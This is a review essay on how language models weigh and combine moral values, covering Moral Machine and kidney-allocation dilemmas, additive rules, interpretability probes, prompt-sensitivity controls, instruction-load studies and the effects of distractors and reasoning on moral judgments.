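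One test of whether a model adds up the values of moral acts doesn't depend on the scale. If two people have an act in common, it contributes the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect an additive comparison between them. If a model's comparison of two people changed after both had also returned a lost wallet, the model could not be adding, whatever values it gave the acts. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs of profiles that shared an act, so none of their comparisons tests this directly.

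They also acknowledge that their design can't distinguish adding from averaging, since every profile has exactly two acts. Profiles of different lengths could do so. For example, someone who rescued a stranger and gave away a sandwich would have a higher total but a lower average than someone who only rescued a stranger.

Even a complete account of this rule might not apply to dilemmas about rescue. One person's acts are all evidence about the same character, so it may make sense for an act of great courage to change how we see a small lie. A patient's age and number of dependents are separate reasons for giving that patient the kidney, and neither changes the meaning of the other in that way. Giving one patient the kidney also means another goes without it, whereas nobody loses anything when a model judges one stranger to be a better person than another.

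### People don't simply add either

Zhang and colleagues gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. In five of them, one profile had a much higher sum, and 91.2% of the answers agreed with the models. The other five compared a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to a profile with two minor virtues. Only 62.4% of the answers to these agreed with the models, although a majority did so in every comparison. All ten models ranked the same profile higher each time. If there is an extremity premium, people appear to share it on average, but many individuals don't.

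Zhang and colleagues review earlier research which found that people do not simply add moral considerations together. When someone has committed two wrongs, people's overall judgment leans towards the worse one. Good deeds make up for bad ones only in part, and a large good deed offsets little more than a small one. People also give extra weight to behaviour that is negative or extreme.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should save. It started with an additive model that gave each type of character a value and summed the values in each group. The model subtracted a penalty if saving the group required the car to swerve, and another if the group was crossing illegally. With 22 adjustable numbers, the model correctly predicted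 75.6% of decisions that were not used to fit it.

A neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same information in any way, predicted 76.8% of decisions. Because people disagree, even predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time. Addition therefore captured most of what was predictable.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the additive model missed in the dilemmas where it and the network disagreed most. They did not use the largest errors in the raw data, because those can be flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans.

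Many of the largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In the additive model, the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together exceeded the difference in value between the person and the animal, so the model predicted that most people would let the person die. Most people saved the person, although a substantial minority did not. The majority's choices were closer to a lexicographic rule that ranks species first.

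Agrawal and colleagues then found a pattern in people's choices that an additive rule cannot explain, whatever values it assigns. Suppose the choice is between saving a girl and saving an old woman, and then an adult woman is added to each side. As in the test with a shared act, an additive rule must treat the two dilemmas alike, because the addition is the same on both sides. People did treat them alike when the girl's group was crossing legally or there was no signal. When her group was crossing illegally, they were less willing to save it if it included the adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult.

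They tested this in a new experiment with preregistered predictions. They found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted none. Two other experiments confirmed further interactions. In one, people saved criminals over dogs less often than they saved other humans over dogs, and the gap was larger than the low value they gave criminals in other choices would predict.

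These patterns come from the choices of large groups, and some may result from mixing people who follow different rules. Still, they undermine any argument that a model handles values badly merely because it doesn't add them, since the human choices used as the benchmark are also mostly additive but have systematic exceptions.

### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can also look for the rule in a network's internal activity. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network of about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine decisions. The network is small enough to examine closely, though it isn't a language model. They derived a weight for each character from the network's choices between pairs. Adding up these weights gave the same answer as the network in 92.1% of dilemmas, while always naming the more common side would have matched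 77.7%.

They then identified 45 neurons, out of 256 in one part of the network, whose activity tracked which side had the higher total. Disabling them reduced the agreement only from 92.1% to 90.8%. The network's choices are close to those of a weighted sum, but these neurons contribute little to them, even in a network this simple.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of six moral values, including care, to tell sentences about that value from matched neutral ones. Each classifier defines a direction in the space. Further classifiers gave directions for 15 kinds of dilemma in which two values conflict. In one dilemma about care and authority, a nurse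 gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony.

Reblitz-Richardson found that the two values in a dilemma contribute to a model's representation of it, but that most of the representation lies outside the plane defined by the two values' directions. The paper measured how much of the representation lay in that plane on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that it was simply a combination of the two values. In a model with about a billion parameters, the average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes defined by values that the dilemma didn't involve. In a model with seven billion parameters, the averages were 0.090 and 0.032.

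Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest may include the conflict itself, but much of it could come from differences in writing style. The sentences about single values were plain statements, while the dilemmas were short narratives, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this as a likely source of the gap. The directions also came from only 16 training pairs for each kind of dilemma.

This measurement reveals little about how a model decides, because the classifiers distinguish dilemmas from neutral text and don't indicate which side of a dilemma the model favours. Reblitz-Richardson found that the two values contribute about equally, and interpreted this as a sign that the model represents the conflict without having resolved it. But a model that always put care before authority would still have to recognise that a text involved both. The models were also small and had not been trained to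 follow instructions, and the study showed that the information is present but included no controlled test of whether the models use it.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing use because it reports interventions in 14 models. Adding a single direction to the models' internal activity shifted their moral judgments, but it also shifted every other kind of judgment in the study, and the same neurons responded to moral and other normative comparisons. A direction that changes a model's moral judgments may therefore not be specific to morality. To identify a rule for combining values, researchers would need to find a quantity inside the model that tracks how far one option is ahead of the other as each attribute varies, and show that changing it changes the model's choice.

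## Are the failures a matter of not following instructions?

A model may change its answer between two versions of a dilemma for reasons unrelated to morality. It may have misunderstood the prompt, or it may favor one label regardless of what the options are. In either case, it should also make mistakes when the answer is obvious.

The only instructions in the Moral Machine studies' prompts are to choose one of two cases and to respond with one word. The prompts don't specify how to weigh the people involved, whereas the benchmark *CORDA* (2026) compares a model's default moral choices with its choices under a stated ranking. Before calculating flip rates, Oh and Demberg discarded every answer that didn't pick a case, so all the changes they counted came from answers that followed the instruction to choose. It remains unclear whether the chosen label depended on the content of the case.

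### A choice with an obvious answer

Oh and Demberg tested this with a *non-dilemma control*, a task in the same format as the dilemmas but with an obviously right answer. They kept the labels, the opening about a zebra crossing and the question of which case is better for autonomous driving. In their example, the car in Case 1 continues ahead and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red. In Case 2 it swerves and all three survive. Nobody else is at risk, so Case 2 is the right answer.

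The first label was correct in 50.11% of the items, so a model that always gave the same label would score about 50%. The four models answered under the same sixteen prompts as before.

| Model | Average accuracy, "Case" labels | Average accuracy, "(A)/(B)" labels | Correct on all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89.50% | 51.30% | 4.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.35% | 81.47% | 27.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.26% | 90.94% | 22.85% |
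| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.35% | 94.12% | 64.52% |

Oh and Demberg argue that the larger models understand the format, so their trouble with dilemmas must come from a failure to represent moral values properly or to reason about how the values combine. They think Llama 2 7B doesn't follow the instructions reliably and also can't reason about moral values.

They are right that Llama 2 7B has trouble with the format. With "(A)/(B)" labels it did no better than guessing on average, and when the prompt told it never to start its response with "I", it answered "(B)" 99.89% of the time. It could evidently read the options, since its accuracy rose to 92.67% when (B) came before (A). But if a model gives the same label whatever the options contain, its answers can't show whether it can reason about moral values. The prompts with "(A)/(B)" labels in their usual order therefore don't support the second half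 of the diagnosis.

(Some of this model's scores are stranger still. With "(A)/(B)" labels it got only 29.94% right when the prompt asked which case was better "for you". A model that sticks to one label can't score that low. Either it often failed to give a valid answer and such failures counted as errors, or it actively favoured the fatal case.)

A model's answer to a control item can change between two prompts only if at least one of the two answers is wrong. With "Case" labels, the 70B model was wrong on 0.29% of control items under the original prompt and on an average of 0.70% under the seven changed versions. So at most about 1% of its control answers can have changed, whereas the same seven changes altered 16.44% of its answers to dilemmas. Trouble with the labels or with one-word answers can't account for that difference.

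The "(A)/(B)" labels are a less clear case. When (B) came before (A), accuracy on the control fell to 79.15% for the 70B model and to 48.28%, no better than chance, for Llama 3 8B. Even in the largest model, the format must explain some of the changed answers to dilemmas under that prompt.

### What else the control changes

It is harder to conclude that the larger models fail because of the values, since the control differs from a dilemma in at least three ways. In the control, saving one group doesn't mean letting another die, there is a right answer, and the options are easier to read. Any of these differences could explain the higher scores.

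Each case in a dilemma mentions both groups, whereas in the control one case mentions only deaths and the other only survival. A model could get every control item right by avoiding the case with the word "death", without working out who is involved. That shortcut fails in a dilemma because people or pets die in both cases, so a model could pass the control and still confuse the victims with the survivors in a dilemma, as PaLM 2 seems to have done in Takemoto's study.

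The flip rates for single attributes help show which models misread the dilemmas. Dilemmas between humans and pets have the full two-group format, and the 70B model's flip rate on them was only 4% when the groups swapped places. The model must have identified who dies in nearly all of them, so misreading is unlikely to explain its 73% flip rate on age.

Llama 3 8B, by contrast, had a flip rate of 64% on humans and pets in the same test, although it got about 97% of the control items right when their contents swapped places. It seems more likely that the model failed to track who dies once each case described two groups than that it has no preference for people over pets.

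The second change, a clear right answer, matters because it lets the model favor one option by a wide margin. Oh and Demberg expected high scores partly because developers train models on data that treat harming people as unacceptable. A change in wording may shift a model's preference equally in both tasks but reverse its answer only when the choice is close.

Suppose that swapping labels lowers a model's log-odds of choosing its preferred option by 1. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of choosing that option. If they start at 4, the probability falls from 98% to 95%, and the answer hardly ever changes. If they start at 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, and the model now usually picks the other option. The swap changes the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, so the different outcomes are due to the starting log-odds and not to the model's ability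 to reason about values.

Evidence for this pattern also comes from tasks without moral content. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that when models answered questions about medical images, the answers that changed with rewording tended to be the ones the models had been less certain of. If we pick one answer that changed and one that didn't, the model was less certain of the first about 82% of the time. Setting aside the least certain fifth of the answers cut the share that changed from 12.1% to 5.7%. Medical questions have right answers, so a model can be unstable without facing a conflict of values. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's choices between kidney patients also changed more often when the two patients were closely matched.

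The change that Oh and Demberg emphasise is conflict. But they describe the age, sex and fitness dilemmas as each varying only one attribute. If that is right, an inability to weigh attributes against one another can't explain the high flip rates on those dilemmas.

### Sixteen chances to slip

The 70B model gave the right answer under all sixteen prompts for 64.52% of the control items, but it gave the same answer under all sixteen for only 12.61% of the dilemmas. The gap looks so large partly because requiring sixteen answers to agree magnifies small differences.

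Suppose a model gives its usual answer with probability *p* under each prompt, and a slip under one prompt makes a slip under another neither more nor less likely. It then gives its usual answer all sixteen times with probability *p*¹⁶. We can work backwards from the two figures:

- Control: *p* = 0.6452^(1/16) ≈ 0.97
- Dilemmas: *p* = 0.1261^(1/16) ≈ 0.88

(In a dilemma, the model could also agree with itself by giving its less usual answer sixteen times, but at this rate the chance of that is negligible.)

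The gap thus shrinks from 52 percentage points to about nine. The difference is still real, since the model departs from its usual answer under about 12% of prompts in a dilemma and about 3% in the control, making departures more than four times as common in a dilemma.

These estimates fit the rest of the data well. If a model gives its usual answer 88% of the time, two of its answers to the same dilemma should differ in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21%, of cases. On average, the fifteen changed prompts altered 21% of the 70B model's answers. Its average accuracy on the control over the sixteen prompts was 96.7%, close to the estimated 97%.

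Errors weren't equally common under all sixteen prompts, though. The 70B model made at least one error on 35.48% of the control items, and it got more than half of those items wrong under the unusual prompt that put (B) before (A), where its error rate was 20.85%. That one prompt therefore had a large effect on the overall figure.

The same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives about 91% per prompt on the control and 76% on dilemmas. It doesn't work for Mistral 7B because that model's errors on the control fell largely on the same items. If the errors had been independent, Mistral 7B would have got only about 7% of the items right under all sixteen prompts, but it got 27.35% right.

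This arithmetic also affects tests of instruction following. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models a writing task with up to ten compatible instructions, such as including certain words or avoiding a punctuation mark. With five instructions, 57.4% of the answers satisfied all of them, and with ten, only 21.3% did. If models followed or missed each instruction independently, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 89% and 86% per instruction, a small decline. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that GPT-4o's measured success rate on individual instructions in this test was 94% with one instruction and 85% with ten.

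### Do the models have too much to keep track of?

The control does not rule out one version of the instruction hypothesis, in which a model follows simple instructions well but loses track as the amount of material grows. The control has less to read and only one group to think about, so a model could pass it and still be overloaded by a dilemma.

Several studies have measured how performance falls as the number of instructions grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules never changed, including a word-count range, a required first word and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often the models followed every rule in an essay.

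| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

These figures also count a response as a success only if it follows every rule. If success on each rule were independent of the others, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules would correspond to following each rule 96.5% of the time. That average probably understates the effect of adding more rules, because the five fixed rules are harder than the rest and make up a smaller share of a longer list.

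Kutomanov argues that studies like this confuse the number of instructions with the difficulty of the task. When all the instructions apply to the same text, each new one restricts how the model can satisfy the others. In the coding test by Harada and colleagues, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept their lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in 2% and 20% of cases when there were five others. Six rules is not many, so the decline probably has much to do with how the rules interact.

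In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) similarly found, in tests with up to ten instructions, that tension and conflict between instructions are an important reason performance falls as more are added. So when a model seems overloaded by a small number of instructions, it may be struggling to satisfy them all at once. Moral dilemmas are similar in that no choice can honour every consideration. But a model that saves the younger of two patients instead of the one with dependents has not necessarily made a mistake, as it would have by breaking one of two compatible rules.

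Kutomanov measured load separately by using rules that could not interfere with one another. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and 18 or 19 at the highest density of replacements.

Load can also come from the number of options. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked models to find the one correct answer among 5 to 160 candidates, and accuracy fell on every task as the list grew. Longer prompts don't seem to be the main reason. When they kept the candidates the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, the three models' accuracy barely fell or even rose on general questions, and fell by an average of 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on medical questions.

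As the number of candidates grew, the models' preference for the correct answer over its strongest rival weakened, and they had more trouble finding correct answers late in the list. With 160 candidates, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy by roughly 20 points by having the model compare small groups first. But a moral dilemma has only two options, so the load from comparing candidates is as low as it can be.

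Another test is closer to what a dilemma requires, because the models had to combine several pieces of information into one answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items at once. In one task, a model had to judge whether each review was positive and report the total. All the models had got every item right when it was given alone. Performance declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and then collapsed, with success rates below 20% at 2,000. The number of items affected performance more than the length of the text did.

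### How heavy is the load in a dilemma?

A kidney choice involves two patients with three to five attributes each, or six to ten values in total. A Moral Machine dilemma has up to ten characters and three situational factors, and the prompt describes both groups twice. These numbers are at or below the low end of the range where most of the load studies found serious trouble.

Considering an attribute is probably also easier than following a rule, because a model given ten rules has to write a text that satisfies all of them, while a model given ten values has to produce only one label.

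Some results do suggest that models have trouble with even a small number of constraints. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions from practical applications that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions perfectly. But a model that met each constraint about 90% of the time would score about that low if the constraints were independent, and these instructions were far longer than a description of two patients.

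Kutomanov also describes a memory test that Gong and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5. The task was to decide whether each letter in a series matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. The model's performance showed a limit much like the human one, although the test never went back more than three steps. But unlike the letter to be matched, which changes at every step, the facts of a dilemma stay the same and remain available to the model.

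In another study that Kutomanov reviews, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always followed its requirement when there was only one, but followed only 74% of them when there were six. The requirements had accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating them at the end raised models' compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the requirements in the conversation, whereas a dilemma presents everything in a single short prompt.

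If models were overloaded, their moral choices should also become less orderly as attributes are added, but the evidence mostly contradicts this. The 70B model was less steady when the groups differed in only one respect than in the full set of dilemmas. The additive formula that Freedman and Toni fitted worked about as well with six attributes as with four. In the kidney study, models agreed with people on lopsided choices even when all five attributes differed.

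Overload is therefore an unlikely explanation for the larger models' behaviour. It remains possible for small models, since Qwen 27B, which is much larger than Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, broke at least one rule in about 40% of its essays when given only ten rules. But if the car dilemmas overloaded the small models, the long descriptions and the labels probably contributed more than the moral attributes did. Llama 2 7B was far steadier in the shorter, unlabelled format that Jin and colleagues used, even though the people still differed in age, sex or fitness.

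## Are models unable to weigh values, or is something else missing?

Oh and Demberg conclude that models which pass an obvious control task but waver on dilemmas must have trouble with moral values themselves. This conclusion doesn't distinguish between several possible explanations. A model might be unable to combine weighted attributes into a single choice, or it might be able to do that but have no settled weights to apply. It might overlook relevant facts or respond to irrelevant ones. It might also give no weight to whether the car spares a man or a woman, in which case its wavering is not obviously a failure.

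### Can a model learn to combine weights?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary agents. Each agent faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each agent's five weights at random from −100 to +100, so an agent was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each agent followed the weighted additive rule, picking the option with the higher weighted total.

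The models were trained on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, but were never given the weights. They then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers estimated from these choices which weights the models were using. The estimates had a correlation of .84 with the agents' true weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

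Models from 2024, including a small one, can therefore learn to weigh five attributes at once. But they needed fine-tuning to do it, and may have weighed the attributes differently before. The choices also had no moral content. Weighing ceiling height takes the same arithmetic as weighing a patient's age, but developers also train models not to discriminate between people, and a choice between condos would not test the effects of that training.

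Fine-tuning on human kidney decisions produced weaker results, but the training examples mixed the choices of 132 people without identifying who made each one. By contrast, Plunkett and colleagues gave every agent a name and a rule it always followed.

They also had the fine-tuned models choose for 100 agents that had not appeared in training, and asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights had a correlation of .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini with the weights estimated from their choices. Arbitrary choices would not have produced these correlations. In Freedman and Toni's study, an additive formula predicted models' choices between drugs, policies and software. Together, these results make it unlikely that models are generally unable to combine attributes.

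### Weights that a model has not settled

A model may be able to apply any weights it is given and still have none of its own. This would be likely if the model chose correctly when the prompt supplied the weights and inconsistently when the prompt left them out. The inconsistency would also have to be confined to trade-offs, because single contrasts and dominance cases require knowing only which value of each attribute is better, not how much each attribute matters.

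Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested a simple trade-off of this kind, in which a model decides whether to send a patient to an emergency department. It can miss a real emergency or refer someone who didn't need to go. Suppose a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care. Referral is then the better choice when

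pR > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should refer patients whose probability is above 50%. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, it should refer anyone above about 9%.

The researchers asked each model for the probability and, in a separate query, for a decision. Using 1,248 versions of clinical cases, they inferred the value of *R* that best explained each model's decisions. When the prompt stated *R*, the inferred value for GPT-5.4 matched it closely even with minimal reasoning. The values for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also matched closely with reasoning on, but hardly changed with reasoning off or at a minimum. The values for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but not far enough, particularly when the prompt set *R* to extreme values such as 0.1 or 100.

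When the prompt left *R* out, the default values varied widely between models and shifted with the amount of reasoning. Variation between models doesn't mean that any one of them lacks a weight. The stronger models do seem to have a default weight, at least in triage, because their default decisions came closer to the best that their own probability estimates allowed. That would be unlikely if they applied a different threshold to each patient.

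There is less evidence about how models use supplied weights when values conflict between people. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a system that names a target value in the prompt. In one demonstration, the target was high moral desert, the idea that people who behave well deserve more, and the model treated someone who had tried to stop a thief before the thief. This single example shows that a model can respond to a priority, but it doesn't show whether a model can balance one priority against another.

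The best sign of unsettled moral weights comes from the kidney study. Llama 3.3 was consistent when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking. When the two conflicted, it put drinking first if it could see its earlier answers and picked Patient A if it couldn't. We would expect this from a model that has a consistent preference on each attribute but no fixed weighting between them. Perhaps its earlier answers served as precedents.

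This explanation doesn't fit every model, since GPT-5.2's rankings of moral wrongs barely changed with the order of presentation.

### Overlooking what matters

Test dilemmas usually state the relevant attributes and little else, whereas in ordinary life people first have to pick them out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six models short moral stories and five tasks: list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same tasks. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

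The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. The second used 12 from an unpublished collection, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove morally loaded language. According to the preprint by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), the researchers also deliberately included irrelevant information. The published version does not list this among its methods, although its abstract still describes relevant features embedded among irrelevant details.

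The researchers used the comparisons to estimate a score β for each model relative to the human answers. A model with score β should beat the human answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). The table lists the probabilities calculated from their scores, with a dash where a model did not differ significantly from people.

| Model | Noticing, published stories | Noticing, new stories | Weighting, published stories | Weighting, new stories |
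|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 57% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 47% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | – | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

No model did worse than people on the published stories, but three did worse at noticing relevant features in the new ones. Two of those three also did worse at weighting the features, by almost the same margin. Each model could weight only the features it had listed, so a poor list probably lowered both scores. On the new stories, no model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This pattern fits a problem with noticing better than a problem with weighing. A stronger test would have given the models the right features for the new stories and asked them only for weights.

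The size of the reversal is uncertain. Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each story but the first answer from each model. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal by itself, but the second group of people may simply have written better answers. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public on any task. Either training in ethics doesn't help with stories like these, or the people comparing the answers were judging them partly on something else, such as style.

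A model can also go wrong by responding to something irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short account of an unrelated experience before each moral scenario, linking the two with the word "Later". Ten accounts were pleasant, such as a quiet Saturday breakfast, ten were neutral, and ten were unpleasant, such as an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk at a train station.

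The table shows results for scenarios where one action is clearly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. Each figure is the average probability of the action that follows a moral rule.

| Model | No distractor | Neutral distractor | Unpleasant distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
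| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's score fell the most, by almost 30 percentage points, but it also fell by about 20 points with neutral text, so most of the drop came from adding any long passage. Label bias may be involved, because each figure averages over both orders of the options, and a model that lost track and always answered "A" would score 50%. Qwen3 provides better evidence that content matters, since its score didn't fall with neutral text but fell 12 points with unpleasant text. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the test, lost about one point.

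The distractors moved the average less in ambiguous scenarios, never by more than about five points. But each action in those scenarios can follow one moral rule and break another, so shifts in opposite directions may cancel out.

Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant context. The loss from unpleasant text shrank from about 12 points to 2 for Qwen3, but it grew slightly for Llama and Gemma.

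These failures probably explain little of the wavering on short dilemmas. When Freedman and Toni made one drug attribute irrelevant, it was the main reason for at most 1.6% of choices, according to their fitted formula. So when a prompt clearly lists a few attributes, even fairly small models can pick out the relevant ones.

### When neither answer is better

Suppose a model gives sex no weight. If a man and a woman are in danger and nothing else differs, its answer may depend only on which of them the prompt mentions first. A researcher who counts how often the answer flips when the order is reversed will record a failure, but many people would say the model was right not to prefer either person. Bigman and Gray's work suggests that people may not want self-driving cars to treat lives unequally.

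Indifference fits much of what Oh and Demberg found for Llama 3.1 70B. When the groups swapped places, the model's choices stayed fairly steady on species and number but were close to random on sex and fitness. They were also close to random on age, which is harder to explain because Llama 3.3 70B, a later version, usually gave the kidney to the younger patient. The two results are compatible if the model treats age as a sign of how long a transplant will benefit someone rather than as a measure of whose life is worth more.

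A result from Jin and colleagues counts against complete indifference. In their format without labels, Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in only 4.9% of cases when the groups swapped places. If sex and fitness made up even a fifth of those dilemmas, arbitrary answers to them should have changed about a tenth of all choices. So something about the groups was determining the answers. It could be a moral preference too slight to show up when the prompt is long and has labels. It could also be a trivial fact about language, such as "women" being a more likely completion of the sentence than "men".

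The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can show how strongly it favours one option, which the answer alone doesn't. *Dropouts in Confidence* reports these probabilities for 32 open models on nine types of Moral Machine dilemma, with 1,000 dilemmas of each type. The researchers began each model's answer with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" coming next. They defined confidence as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the probability of the more likely number, so confidence is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty.

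Low confidence suggests indifference, but high confidence doesn't rule it out, because the model may be confident about a label. A second measure in the paper, *mutual information*, helps to separate the two. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Mutual information measures how much the model's answer depends on which dilemma it is given. It is the entropy of the model's average probability across dilemmas minus the average of its entropies on each dilemma. Entropy is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

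The table shows both measures for three invented models. For each model, answering "Case 1" spares the young in half of the dilemmas and the old in the other half.

| Model | Chance of "Case 1" when it spares the young | Chance of "Case 1" when it spares the old | Confidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the young | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
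| Indifferent, with a habit of answering "Case 1" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0 |

The model that prefers the young has an average probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Its entropy on each dilemma is only 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53. The model with the labelling habit is just as confident, but its answer doesn't depend on the dilemma at all. (The reverse inference is weaker. Mutual information above zero shows that the model is responding to something in the dilemmas, but that could be whether the car swerves.)

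Confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and Llama models tended to be hesitant. People strongly prefer to save more lives and are divided over whether the car should swerve, but most models were about equally confident in both kinds of dilemma. If confidence reflected moral weights, we would expect a model to be less confident about attributes to which it gives little weight. A general tendency to be decisive, or a labelling habit, would explain the pattern better.

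The same measures suggest why dropout improved agreement with people. Dropout raised mutual information but barely changed the models' average uncertainty about individual dilemmas. This means the models' answers depended more on the dilemma, as we would expect if dropout had weakened a tendency to favour one label.

A model can also give an attribute no weight as a matter of principle. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The models could choose either patient or a random draw. People gave the kidney to the patient without that history 67.6% of the time. The models did so 9.4% of the time with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off, and most of them nearly always chose the random draw.

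In related scenarios, the models rated patients as responsible for such habits about as much as people did, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. But they rated allocating a kidney on that basis as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in cases where a model rated the patient as highly responsible and still chose at random. In most of these cases, the reasoning recognised the patient's responsibility but put equal treatment first.

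Without the option of a random draw, a model like this would have to pick a patient arbitrarily, and its answers might look incoherent. But in the study by Dickerson and colleagues, most models hardly ever flipped a coin when they could. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their own scenarios, which made the medical effects of the behaviour equal, so the patients differed only in blame.

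### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many developers let users switch a model's reasoning on and off, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made this comparison for five models on 100 moral scenarios. Reasoning changed the usual verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the differences between models may reflect the settings more than the models.

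Rewording rarely changed a verdict, with or without reasoning. In a test of ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Claude and DeepSeek did so in all ten without reasoning and in nine with it. These models were far more consistent than those in the car dilemmas, but they were also newer, and they judged a described situation instead of matching a label to one of two groups. Either difference could explain the greater consistency.

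Madur also wrote ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a demographic detail such as nationality or religion. With reasoning on, the number of sets in which the verdict varied fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Changes this small are only a hint that reasoning makes judgments more even-handed.

Reasoning helped more clearly when models had to apply supplied weights, as in the triage results for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. It also made Qwen3 4B less sensitive to distractors. In a smaller test with 50 clear scenarios, unpleasant text lowered the probability of the better action from 95.5% to 88.0% without reasoning, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% with it.

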